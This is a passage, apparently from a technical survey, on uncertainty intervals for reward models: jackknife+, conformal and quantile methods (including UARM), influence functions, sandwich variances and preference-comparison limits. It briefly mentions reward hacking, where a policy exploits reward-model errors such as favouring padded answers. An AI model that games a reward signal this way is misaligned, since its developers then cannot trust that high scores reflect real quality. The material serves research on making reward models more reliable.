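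Summing the squared effects makes the standard error useful locally. Each effect is of order 1/n, so its square is of order 1/n². The sum of n squares is then of order 1/n, and the standard error, its square root, is of order 1/√n. With 60,000 ratings, the standard error is about 245 times as large as a typical effect. The formula also contains no residuals from other responses, so no large constant term hides the differences between responses.

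In the nine-rating example, the standard error for the new response is 1.45. It would be 0 for a response on which all nine models agreed, but the jackknife+ interval would narrow only from 3.3 to 3.0. Similarly, in the five-neighbor model, if the sixth-nearest neighbor is rated 5, the standard error is about 1.6 when the five nearest are rated 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10, and 0 when they are all rated 5.

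The sum also magnifies seed noise. If independent seeds spread a prediction with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on a 0-to-10 scale, the formula gives about 24 points with 60,000 ratings. Averaging over seeds reduces this noise but requires many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of deleting each of 50 training examples from a small language model, GPT-2, and averaged over 50 seeds. This took 2,550 training runs, even though each seed used the same initial weights and data order with and without the deleted example. Doing the same for 60,000 ratings would take about three million runs.

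Even a perfect calculation would measure only sampling variability, not bias. Suppose the training answers average 150 words, with a standard deviation of 75, and ratings rise with length by 0.4 points per 75 words. A linear model that gives an average answer 5 points will give a 900-word answer 9. Judges might find the long answer padded and give it 3. Every leave-one-out model learns the same trend, so their predictions barely differ. If the ratings have one point of noise, the standard error is 0.004 for a 150-word answer and 0.04 for the 900-word one. The standard error is correctly larger for the long answer, but it is still far smaller than the actual error of six points.

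Maurice Quenouille originally developed the jackknife to reduce bias, but his correction targets bias that disappears as the sample grows. The model's mistake about long answers is not that kind of bias, because adding more short answers would not correct it.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every response

Conditional coverage would require intervals wide enough for the padded answer too, but no useful method can guarantee such coverage without assumptions about the data. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber and colleagues credit the proof of this to Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014). The proof works by changing the data in a region too small for anyone to notice.

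Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every response and every distribution. For any response x, we can imagine a second world identical to ours except in a region around x, where every rating equals some number y. If this region contains one in 60 million responses, a training set of 60,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of including any of them, so the method almost always receives the same data in both worlds and returns the same interval at x. In the second world, that interval must contain y at least 90% of the time, so in ours it must contain y at least 89.9% of the time. This holds for every number y, so the interval's expected length is infinite.

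If ratings run from 0 to 10, the same argument gives an expected length of about 9. A developer could get the same expected length without any data by returning the whole scale nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise.

Estimating the typical judge's opinion instead of predicting a single rating doesn't avoid the problem. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, finding an interval for the median rating of a given response is as hard as predicting the next rating. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the mean.

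Barber and colleagues then considered the weaker goal of 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of responses. A method with 99% overall coverage achieves this because it misses only 1% of all responses, which is at most a tenth of any such group even if every miss falls in it. They proved that no method can achieve the weaker goal with intervals substantially shorter on average than those needed for 99% overall coverage. With normally distributed errors, a 99% margin is 57% larger than a 90% margin, and if the margin is constant, intervals for ordinary responses are also that much wider.

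Coverage is still practical for groups that the developer lists in advance, even if they overlap. For example, a developer might want 90% coverage for long answers and for medical answers. Barber and colleagues calculate a margin from the held-out errors in each group, and give each new response the largest margin among the groups it belongs to. A long medical answer would get the larger of the two margins.

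Defining groups by similarity, for instance as every ball of nearby responses in a model's feature space, would be more convenient but allows too many groups. With 4,096 features and at most 2,047 ratings in total, any method that guarantees coverage in all such balls for exchangeable data has the same lower limit on interval length as one that guarantees coverage in every possible group. A short list of groups avoids this limit.

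### Learning where the ratings spread out

Developers can try to make intervals wider where the model's errors are larger, even though only marginal coverage is guaranteed. The main approach, from *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), is to train a model to predict a range of ratings for each response and then correct the range using held-out data.

Quantile regression finds the range using the pinball loss, which penalizes predictions that are too low and too high unequally. For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 per point when the rating is above the prediction and 0.05 per point when it is below. The average penalty is smallest when 5% of ratings lie above the prediction, because raising the prediction slightly then reduces the penalty for those ratings by as much as it increases the penalty for the rest (0.95 × 5% = 0.05 × 95%). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction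 and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that developers can add quantile regression to almost any model by changing its loss function.

The predicted percentiles may be inaccurate, so the method measures how far each held-out rating falls outside its predicted range, counting the distance as negative if the rating is inside. With 99 held-out ratings and a target of 90%, the 90th smallest distance is the correction c. As *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) sets out, the interval is then

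[q̂_lo(x) − c, q̂_hi(x) + c],

where q̂_lo and q̂_hi are the predicted lower and upper percentiles. If the model predicts 5.5 to 6.5 for one response and 2 to 9 for another, a correction of 0.4 gives [5.1, 6.9] and [1.6, 9.4]. Marginal coverage is at least 90% if the held-out and new responses are exchangeable, however poor the predicted percentiles are.

Leave-one-out methods can vary the width in a similar way. Suppose each leave-one-out model also predicts the typical size of its error, σ̂₋ᵢ(x). When building the jackknife+ interval for x, the developer can divide each residual by σ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ) and multiply the result by σ̂₋ᵢ(x). The proof of 1 − 2α coverage still works because it only compares the errors of two responses under the same model, and those errors can be scaled. The local information would then come from the predicted error sizes instead of leaving out data.

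Whether the learned widths are informative depends on the features. The closest evidence on coverage comes from language models that rate text or images directly. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts conformal intervals around such ratings and uses the intervals' width to measure uncertainty. In *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), conformalized quantile regression nearly always covered about 90% of ratings but gave the widest intervals of the methods tested. Some alternatives gave narrower intervals but often covered less than 85%.

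*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) found a more complete failure with a model that rates responses about images. After adjustment to the rating scale, conformalized quantile regression returned the entire scale, [1, 5], for every response. The paper attributes this to features that predicted the ratings poorly. Coverage was nearly 100%, but the interval width was again constant.

Another limitation is that the model learns the spread from responses in the training data. If judges disagree about poems, the model can learn to give poems wide intervals, which mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty. For a padded answer unlike anything in the data, the model has to extrapolate both the score and the spread, and the pinball loss doesn't force it to predict a wide interval.

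### UARM: quantile regression for a reward model

Pan and colleagues apply this approach to reward models in a method called UARM (uncertainty-aware reward modeling). They add a small network, or head, to an existing reward model based on Llama 3. The head predicts several quantiles of the rating instead of a single score, and the median serves as the score. Training uses numerical ratings, not comparisons.

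The quantiles divide the possible ratings into K bins, each with a predicted probability of 1/K. Suppose K is 4 and the predicted quantiles for a response are 3, 5.5, 6, 6.4 and 8. The narrowest bin runs from 6 to 6.4, the narrowest pair of neighboring bins from 5.5 to 6.4, and the narrowest run of three from 5.5 to 8. If the actual rating is 7, the response has a conformity score of 3, because the three-bin range is the first of these to contain the rating.

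To calibrate, UARM calculates this score for each held-out response and finds how many bins are enough for at least 90% of them. With three bins, the response above gets an interval from 5.5 to 8, and a response with quantiles of 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9.5 gets an interval from 3 to 9.5. Ordinary conformalized quantile regression adds the same correction everywhere, while an extra bin in UARM adds more width where the model already predicts a wide spread.

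Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches the target for almost every individual response as the calibration set grows. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the theorem assumes that the predicted quantiles approach the true ones and that the ratings for each response have a single peak. The first assumption is the more doubtful one for unfamiliar responses. The second ensures that each longer run of bins contains the shorter ones. Their proof of marginal coverage also uses this nesting, although they list only exchangeability as a condition. If judges split into two camps, the narrowest bin may fall among one camp's ratings and the narrowest pair of bins among the other's, so that step of the proof fails.

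The tests of UARM used three public data sets, HelpSteer (ratings of helpfulness), UltraFeedback (overall quality) and PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm). Each method ranked the test responses by its estimate of uncertainty, and the table shows R² for the half it ranked least uncertain. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing that half's average rating.

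| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Split conformal prediction | 0.378 | 0.609 | 0.866 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The result for split conformal prediction fits the argument about constant widths. If every interval has the same width, the widths give no basis for choosing one half over the other, and the method's R² is close to that of a random half. The comparison doesn't include the jackknife+, but with tens of thousands of ratings and a stable model, ranking by its width would probably do little better.

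UARM's lead is harder to interpret. R² depends on how accurate each method's scores are, as well as on how well the method ranks them by uncertainty. For a given squared error, R² is also higher when the ratings in the selected half vary more. On UltraFeedback, UARM's mean squared error was only 6% lower than that of conformalized quantile regression (0.383 compared with 0.406), so most of the gap in R² (0.794 compared with 0.623) comes from the more varied ratings in UARM's selected half. The improvement on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearer, with a squared error of 0.013 compared with 0.042 for the next best method.

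These figures all measure ranking and accuracy. The main comparison doesn't include the intervals' average width or the share of ratings that fell inside them, so it doesn't test whether the 90% intervals cover 90% of ratings.

Coverage and scale matter for how Pan and colleagues want to use the intervals. During reinforcement learning, they multiply each response's contribution by

σ²_signal / (σ²_signal + σ²_noise),

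where σ²_signal is the estimated variance of true quality within a group of responses and σ_noise is the width of the response's interval divided by 1.645. A wide enough interval would almost eliminate the influence of the padded tip that scored 20.0. But for normally distributed errors, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so this formula doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. With a signal variance of 4 and a true noise variance of 1, the weight is 0.5 instead of 0.8.

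Pan and colleagues report in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model. However, their main experiments only test rating predictions on fixed data sets, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

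## Can leave-one-out predictions be had without retraining a large model for every data point?

Developers can avoid the retraining, but every known shortcut has a drawback. With 60,000 training comparisons, leaving out each one in turn would require 60,000 training runs. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of deleting each comparison, but for large neural networks the estimates often disagree with actual retraining. They are much more accurate if the developer trains only a linear layer on top of a fixed network. Developers can also train a few models on random parts of the data and predict each data point with the models that weren't trained on it.

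### Estimating a deletion from derivatives

Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on training example i for a model with parameters θ, and let θ̂ minimize the average loss over all n examples. Instead of removing example i at once, we can lower its weight by a small amount ε. The new parameters θ(ε) minimize

(1/n) Σⱼ ℓⱼ(θ) − ε ℓᵢ(θ),

and example i has no weight left when ε = 1/n. The slope is zero at the minimum, so

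(1/n) Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ(ε)) − ε ∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this equation at ε = 0 gives H θ′(0) = ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Following the straight line from ε = 0 to ε = 1/n then gives the first-order estimate

θ̂₋ᵢ ≈ θ̂ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂).

This estimate is based on a derivative called the influence function. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ measures how strongly example i pulls on the parameters, and H⁻¹ is large in directions that the full dataset constrains only weakly.

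The simplest model gives every response the same score. For the nine ratings in the earlier example, that score is their average, 6.0. With the loss ½(θ − Yᵢ)², H is 1, so the estimated score without the response rated 9.0 is 6.0 + (6.0 − 9.0)/9 = 5.667. The actual average of the other eight is 5.625. Adding a second-order term, proportional to ε², brings the estimate to 5.630.

For a network with 8 billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods approximate the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient without forming H. The loss may also be flat or curve downward in some directions, which leaves H without a usable inverse. Researchers usually fix this by damping, or adding a small constant λ to the diagonal of H.

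### The discriminative jackknife

In *Discriminative Jackknife*, Ahmed Alaa and Mihaela van der Schaar use these estimates in the jackknife+ formula. For each training example, they estimate θ̂₋ᵢ and use it to compute the leave-one-out residual Rᵢ and the shift in the prediction for the new input, μ̂₋ᵢ(x) − μ̂(x). As in any jackknife+ interval, only the shifts can make the interval's width vary between inputs.

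The pair tested this by training a small network on artificial data, y = x³ plus noise, with most of the training inputs near zero. First-order estimates gave intervals of the same width everywhere. Adding second-order terms made the intervals wider away from zero, where data were scarce.

That is the desired behavior, but it is strange that the second-order terms produced it. They have a factor of 1/n² instead of 1/n, so they should normally be the smaller correction. If they visibly change an interval that the first-order terms leave flat, two terms may not be enough to approximate the retrained models, and retraining may not give the same extra width.

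The pair also compared methods on four standard regression data sets, using two-layer networks with 100 hidden units. The table shows how many test values the 90% intervals contained, followed by a score for how well interval width identified the tenth of predictions with the largest errors (1 is perfect). Monte Carlo dropout measures how much predictions vary when random parts of the network are switched off.

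| Data set | Discriminative jackknife | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 95.9%, 0.87 | 100.0%, 0.67 | 0.0%, 0.87 |
| Housing | 99.8%, 0.80 | 99.6%, 0.86 | 19.4%, 0.62 |
| Energy | 98.1%, 0.77 | 100.0%, 0.84 | 23.6%, 0.80 |
| Kin8nm | 93.8%, 0.88 | 100.0%, 0.83 | 21.8%, 0.82 |

The discriminative jackknife always met the 90% target and often exceeded it, but it did not consistently rank errors better than the alternatives. The ensembles ranked errors about as well on three of the four data sets, but their intervals were far too narrow, partly because an ensemble's spread leaves out the residuals. Poor predictions probably contributed too. On the Yacht data, the ensemble's mean squared error was 328, compared with 27 for the network behind the discriminative jackknife.

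The method guarantees 1 − 2α coverage only with infinitely many terms, when its estimates match the retrained models exactly. In practice it uses two terms, which come with no guarantee. Computation also grows with the number of examples times the number of parameters. This restricts the method to fairly small networks, and *Discriminative Jackknife* names it as the main limitation.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

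In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) checked influence estimates by continuing to train image classifiers without one example at a time. For the handwritten-digit test image with the highest loss, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. In a tiny network for classifying iris flowers, removing weight decay, a form of regularization that penalizes large parameters, lowered the rank correlation from 0.97 to 0.51.

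On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was an unreliable benchmark there. Training for two more epochs on all the images changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of deleting a single image.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the estimate and retraining. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, while the estimate describes a small move from the current one. Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to where they started. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training changes the model even if no example is removed.

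The team showed that influence functions instead approximate what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF gives the result of raising the loss on one example while penalizing changes to the parameters and to the model's predictions on the training data. On handwritten digits, influence estimates for a ResNet-20 had a correlation of 0.09 with retraining from scratch and 0.81 with the PBRF. For a simpler network with two hidden layers, the correlations were −0.55 and 0.98. For regularized logistic regression, which has a single minimum, influence estimates differed little from retraining.

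Work on language models has largely adopted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) defines its estimates through the PBRF, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), on deleting several examples together, uses the PBRF rather than retraining as its reference. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) treats influence as a model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

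The PBRF can identify mislabeled examples, but a leave-one-out interval needs the error that a model would make on an example it had never seen. The difference is greatest for examples that the network has memorized. With squared error,

∇ℓᵢ = −(Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)) ∇μ̂(Xᵢ).

If the network reproduces the rating exactly, the first factor is zero. With damping, the estimated effect of the deletion is then zero, and so is the estimated leave-one-out residual. The second-order term in the discriminative jackknife also vanishes, because it is proportional to the first-order one. If the network reproduces every rating exactly, the interval shrinks to a point, as it does with training residuals. Comparisons have a similar problem, because the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. At p = 0.99, this factor is one-fiftieth of its value at p = 0.5.

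### Influence functions on language and reward models

Tests on language models mostly measure how well influence functions find the right training examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples mixed with more than ten times as many harmless ones. They then looked for the training examples behind the models' harmful responses. Influence methods picked out a harmful example at most 7% of the time for Llama 2 and 21% for Mistral, while simply comparing the models' internal representations succeeded at least 96% of the time.

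In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favorable result with models like GPT-2. They removed all training sentences with some property, such as a grammatical construction, and retrained the model to confirm that it had learned the property from those sentences. The examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average but often lacked the property itself.

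Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on 15,000 comparisons, after flipping about 7% of the labels to favor longer responses. To find the flipped labels, they estimated which comparisons raised the loss on a separate validation set where the better response was concise. This gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The area was 0.71 in a similar test with labels that favored flattery, and about 0.6 for other methods that score each comparison, such as by its distance from the validation data.

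The method also worked on the original labels. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. To keep the computation manageable, the team compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000, and processing 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours.

This is good evidence that influence functions can help clean up preference data, but finding bad labels requires only a rough ranking of comparisons by their total effect on a validation set. An interval requires the size of each comparison's effect on one particular score, and Min and colleagues point out that checking their estimates against exact influence is computationally infeasible for a large language model. Some methods discard size, such as that of Sindlinger and colleagues, who rescale all gradients to the same length so that a few large ones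 don't dominate the ranking.

Unrolled differentiation comes closer to retraining by differentiating through every step of training. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate this calculation after long enough training, even if the loss has many minima. Unrolling tends to be more accurate in experiments but takes more computation. Sindlinger and colleagues chose not to test such methods because they scale poorly to many queries, which is a problem for best-of-64 selection because it involves 64 queries per prompt.

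### A linear head on frozen embeddings

The main objections to influence functions largely disappear if the developer keeps a language model fixed and trains only a linear head. The language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding z, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and the head gives it the score wᵀz. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected one's, and let pᵢ = σ(wᵀdᵢ) be the predicted probability of the recorded choice. With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights, the total loss has a single minimum ŵ. The gradient for comparison i and the Hessian of the total loss are

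gᵢ = −(1 − pᵢ) dᵢ and H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI.

H now comes from the total loss instead of the average, so the factor 1/n disappears, and the deletion estimate is

ŵ₋ᵢ ≈ ŵ + H⁻¹gᵢ = ŵ − (1 − pᵢ) H⁻¹dᵢ.

A surprising choice, where pᵢ is near 0, moves the weights more than an expected one. H has only about 17 million entries, so a computer can invert it once and reuse the inverse for all 60,000 comparisons.

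The Hessian above still includes comparison i. Removing it makes the estimate more accurate, and amounts to dividing the shift by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢᵀH⁻¹dᵢ. The corrected shift is one step of Newton's method on the remaining data. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes such a step as much more accurate than the plain influence estimate, and notes that Daryl Pregibon observed its accuracy for logistic regression in 1981. The hᵢ sum to at most the number of features, so with 4,096 features and 60,000 comparisons they average less than 0.07. The correction matters more when there are few comparisons.

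There are two common ways to turn these quantities into an uncertainty for a score. The Laplace approximation treats the weights as normally distributed around ŵ with covariance H⁻¹, so the variance of the score is

zᵀH⁻¹z.

The infinitesimal jackknife instead adds up the squared effects of all the deletions. Removing comparison i changes the score by about zᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, so the sum is

zᵀH⁻¹(Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ)H⁻¹z.

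Statisticians call this the sandwich variance, because the gradient term sits between two copies of H⁻¹. It approximates the square of the jackknife standard error without retraining. If several comparisons share a prompt, the developer can sum their gradients before forming the products, which approximates deleting the whole prompt.

A score's zero point is arbitrary, and this affects both formulas. Suppose the embeddings of all responses to a prompt share a component of size 3 that cancels out of every training comparison. With λ = 1, this component adds 9 to the Laplace variance of every response's score, although it can't affect which response wins. Replacing z with the difference between two responses' embeddings removes the shared component and gives the uncertainty of the gap between their scores.

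#### When the two variances agree

The two variances agree, apart from the penalty and sampling error, if the comparisons are independent and the predicted probabilities are correct. Suppose the model predicts that judges will choose one response with probability p, and is correct. The squared gradient factor is then (1 − p)² with probability p and p² otherwise. Its average is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), the same factor as in the Hessian. The middle of the sandwich therefore cancels one copy of H⁻¹.

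If the model predicts 90% for some comparisons but judges agree with it only 70% of the time, the average squared factor is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, while the Hessian factor is only 0.09. Unlike the Laplace variance, the sandwich variance accounts for this extra noise.

Overfitting has the opposite effect. If the head assigns a probability of 99% to every recorded choice, the squared factor is 0.0001 and the Hessian factor is 0.0099. Ignoring the penalty, the sandwich variance is then 1/99 of the Laplace variance. This can easily happen if the developer fine-tunes the whole network on the comparisons and then reuses them to calculate the variances.

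Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, compared the Laplace and sandwich covariances on the last layer of an image classifier trained on handwritten digits. They tested whether the classifier's uncertainty could separate digits from images in another data set, NotMNIST. The area under the ROC curve was 0.969 with the Laplace covariance and 0.934 with the sandwich. An ensemble of 500 networks, each trained without 500 of the images, scored 0.966. Including more layers in the Laplace calculation did not improve the result.

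However, the team tuned the overall size of the covariance on held-out data. The experiment therefore supports using the Laplace formula to rank inputs by uncertainty, but not to estimate how large that uncertainty is. A developer who wants to subtract uncertainty from a reward would need both the ranking and the size.

#### What frozen embeddings leave out

Both formulas treat the embeddings as known. Most developers train the whole reward model or a large set of added weights, so leaving out comparisons would also change the embeddings, and neither variance includes that change. This matters less if the developer keeps the language model fixed, but the embeddings can still mislead. Suppose the language model gives a padded answer nearly the same embedding as thorough answers of similar length. The head has plenty of data near that embedding, so the variance is small, even though judges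 would rate the padded answer much lower. The variance is large only if the embedding points in a direction that the training comparisons rarely covered.

### Reusing an ensemble of models

The remaining approach works with any kind of model. Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, train each member of an ensemble on a random sample of the data. This can be a bootstrap sample, which draws n points with replacement, or a subsample, such as half the data. For data point i, they average only the members whose samples didn't include it. This average replaces the leave-one-out model in the jackknife+ formula, both for the residual Rᵢ and for the prediction at a new input.

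Applying the ordinary jackknife+ to an ensemble of 20 models would require training 20 new models for each of the n data points left out, whereas the jackknife+-after-bootstrap uses only the original 20. Each of these models must score all the training data once and then each new response. The remaining computation is averaging and sorting.

The intervals have the same guarantee of at least 1 − 2α coverage as the jackknife+ if the data are exchangeable and both the training and the way the method combines predictions are symmetric. The guarantee also requires the number of ensemble members to be random, which is unusual.

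The number of models is random because the new data point is in none of the samples, while most training points are in some. To restore the symmetry, we can imagine drawing samples from the n training points plus the new one, then discarding every sample that contains the new point. The number left follows a binomial distribution. With half-samples, a developer who wants about five models would flip ten coins and train one model for each head. Kim and colleagues also prove that a fixed number works if the combined prediction is stable, and they expect the difference between a fixed and a random number to be negligible for large ensembles.

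They tested the method on the crime, blog and medical data from the jackknife+ experiments, using ridge regression, random forests and small neural networks. Coverage was close to the 90% target, and the intervals were not consistently wider or narrower than those from jackknife+ applied to an ensemble, which requires much more computation. But each training set had only 40 data points, so the experiments are weak evidence of how the method would perform with a large reward model.

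#### Five members are too few

Large reward models are so expensive to train that developers may want only about five in an ensemble. With so few, some data points will be in every model's training set, leaving no model that can make a leave-one-out prediction for them. A bootstrap sample includes any given point with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63.2% for large n, so the chance that all five samples include it is 0.632⁵, or about 10%. If each model is instead trained on a random half of the data, the chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

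The method still needs a prediction for these points, and Kim and colleagues suggest zero or some other default. The guarantee still holds, but the intervals can become useless. Suppose there are 60,000 ratings from 0 to 10 and five bootstrap samples. About 6,056 ratings then get the default prediction. If the default is zero, each adds −Yᵢ to the list that determines the lower end of the interval. For a 90% interval, the lower end is the 6,000th smallest value in that list, so it will usually be zero or less for every new response. A default in the middle of the scale reduces the problem, and so does a larger ensemble. With ten members, the share of such points falls to about 1% for bootstrap samples and 0.1% for half-samples.

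Even for the other points, the residual comes from only one or two models instead of five, because a typical point is missing from fewer than two of the five bootstrap samples. CV+ with five folds avoids both problems. Each of its five models trains on 80% of the data, and every point is left out of exactly one. The jackknife+-after-bootstrap makes more sense for models that take very little compute to train, such as 20 linear heads on the same embeddings.

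Its intervals have an advantage over those of the plain jackknife+ because they can widen more for responses on which the ensemble members disagree. Members trained on different samples can disagree by much more than two models whose training data differ in a single comparison. But the developer has to plan for different samples before training. If all the members train on the same comparisons and differ only in their random seeds, none of them can provide a leave-one-out prediction for any of those comparisons.

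## What can an interval cover when people give comparisons and not scores?

With comparisons, an interval can cover the next judge's choice, the probability that judges prefer one response, or the difference between the two responses' rewards. Sets for the next choice usually contain both responses, so they give little information. Short intervals for the probability require assumptions or several labels on the same pair, and intervals for the reward difference require a correct model of how judges choose.

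Every interval so far is built from residuals, which comparisons don't provide. Suppose a reward model scores response A at 2.1 and response B at 3.4, and a judge prefers A. The label shows that the model and the judge disagree about the order, but not whether A's score was too low, B's score was too high, or the judge made a choice most others wouldn't.

### Three possible targets

The Bradley–Terry model uses only score differences, so an interval for one response's reward is meaningful only once that prompt has a fixed zero point. Collecting more comparisons doesn't determine that point. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets it at the average reward of the prompt's candidate responses.

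The difference between two rewards doesn't depend on the zero point, but its unit still comes from the model. Under Bradley–Terry, a difference of 1 means that 73% of judges prefer the better response. Judges would make the same choices if they were half as sensitive to quality and every reward were twice as large, so a reward difference has no definite size until someone fixes the judges' sensitivity.

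Let X stand for a prompt and its two responses, and let p(X) be the probability that a judge prefers A. The reward difference under Bradley–Terry is

Δ(X) = r(A) − r(B) = log( p(X) / (1 − p(X)) ),

so a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a difference of 0.85. The probability exists however judges make up their minds, while the reward difference exists only within a model of their choices. Unlike both of these, the next label also contains the aleatoric noise of a single judge's choice.

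### Sets for the next label

If 70% of judges prefer response A to response B, the set {A} contains the next judge's choice 70% of the time, and {A, B} always contains it. A fixed set with 90% coverage for this pair must therefore contain both responses. A randomized method can reach 90% by returning both responses two-thirds of the time and only A otherwise, since 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9. Even a model with the exact preference probabilities can't reach 90% coverage for this pair with smaller sets on average. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) concludes that covering the label is not a meaningful goal when labels are noisy.

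The jackknife+ has the same problem. Suppose we code a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, judges favor A 70–30 on every pair, and every leave-one-out model correctly predicts 0.7. About 70% of the residuals are then 0.3 and the rest are 0.7, so the 90% margin is 0.7. The interval runs from 0 to 1.4, which includes both possible labels.

Label sets also don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so the two poems and the two proofs from the first section would get the same set.

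LatentCP-DPO tested this on human comparisons from the HelpSteer2 data set, using a fine-tuned model with 0.5 billion parameters. It calibrated 90% sets on 500 pairs and tested them on 1,200 others. The sets contained the human choice 89.0% of the time, close to the target, but their average size was 1.66 responses, which means about 66% of them contained both responses and could not be wrong. The misses, which made up 11% of all pairs, therefore all came from the 34% of sets that contained a single response, and those sets were wrong about a third of the time. A more accurate model would do better, but it couldn't remove the disagreement among judges.

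### Why intervals for the probability stay long

Barber asks whether an interval could cover the preference probability instead, with the guarantee

P(p(X) ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution of the data.

The guarantee only has to hold on average over pairs, so it is weaker than conditional coverage. Even so, it forces the intervals to be long. Suppose every pair has the same preference probability, and let t be the smaller of p and 1 − p. For α below one half, the expected length is at least 1 − α/(2t) if t is larger than α, and t/(2α) otherwise. At the 90% level, this gives:

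| True preference probability | Minimum expected length |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |

If the probabilities vary but all lie between 0.3 and 0.7, the minimum is still at least 0.83. The number of comparisons doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them would not shorten the intervals. The result assumes that the same pair practically never appears twice.

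The proof relies on two worlds that produce the same data. In one, every pair splits judges 70–30. In the other, judges are unanimous on every pair, preferring A in 70% of pairs and B in the rest. Suppose the unanimous world contains 3.6 trillion pairs and a developer collects one label on each of 60,000 random ones. The chance of drawing any pair twice is at most 0.1%. Without repeats, the developer sees A win about 70% of the sampled pairs, just as in the split world. The true probabilities in the unanimous world are all 0 or 1, so the intervals there have to reach those endpoints. These data don't distinguish the two worlds, so a method that relies on them must return equally long intervals in the split world.

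A third example gives the exact bound. Let each pair's preference probability be 1 with a 40% chance, and otherwise a random number drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The average is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the data look the same again. A 90% interval can miss for 10% of the pairs. Even if all the misses fall among the 60% of pairs with random probabilities, the intervals must contain the probability for at least 50 of every 60 such pairs, or 83%. The chance that an interval contains a random number between 0 and 1 is its length, so the average length is at least 0.83. Barber constructs a method whose intervals approach this minimum when the probabilities are easy to estimate, so the bound can't be improved.

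### What assumptions and repeated labels buy back

The unanimous world is implausible because two nearly identical pairs can get opposite verdicts from every judge in it. We can exclude that world by assuming that the probability changes gradually with the features, but learning such a function takes a lot of data. Barber cites an error rate of n^(−1/(2+d)) for nearest-neighbor methods with d features. With ten features, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons. With the 4,096 features of a typical embedding, it is infeasible unless the data lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. A correct logistic model needs only about four times as many comparisons to halve its error. In either case, the coverage depends on an assumption that can't be fully checked with one label per pair.

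Another option is calibration, which concerns averages over groups of pairs. If a model gives many pairs a 70% probability that A is preferred, judges should prefer A in 70% of them. Some methods guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. But the model would still be calibrated if half of those pairs had a true probability of 95% and the other half 45%.

Labeling the same pair more than once gets around the proof directly. Two judges always agree in the unanimous world, but in the split world they agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). This also gives a way to measure how wrong the predicted probabilities are. Let p̂ be the prediction for a held-out pair, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be labels from two judges who choose independently. Then

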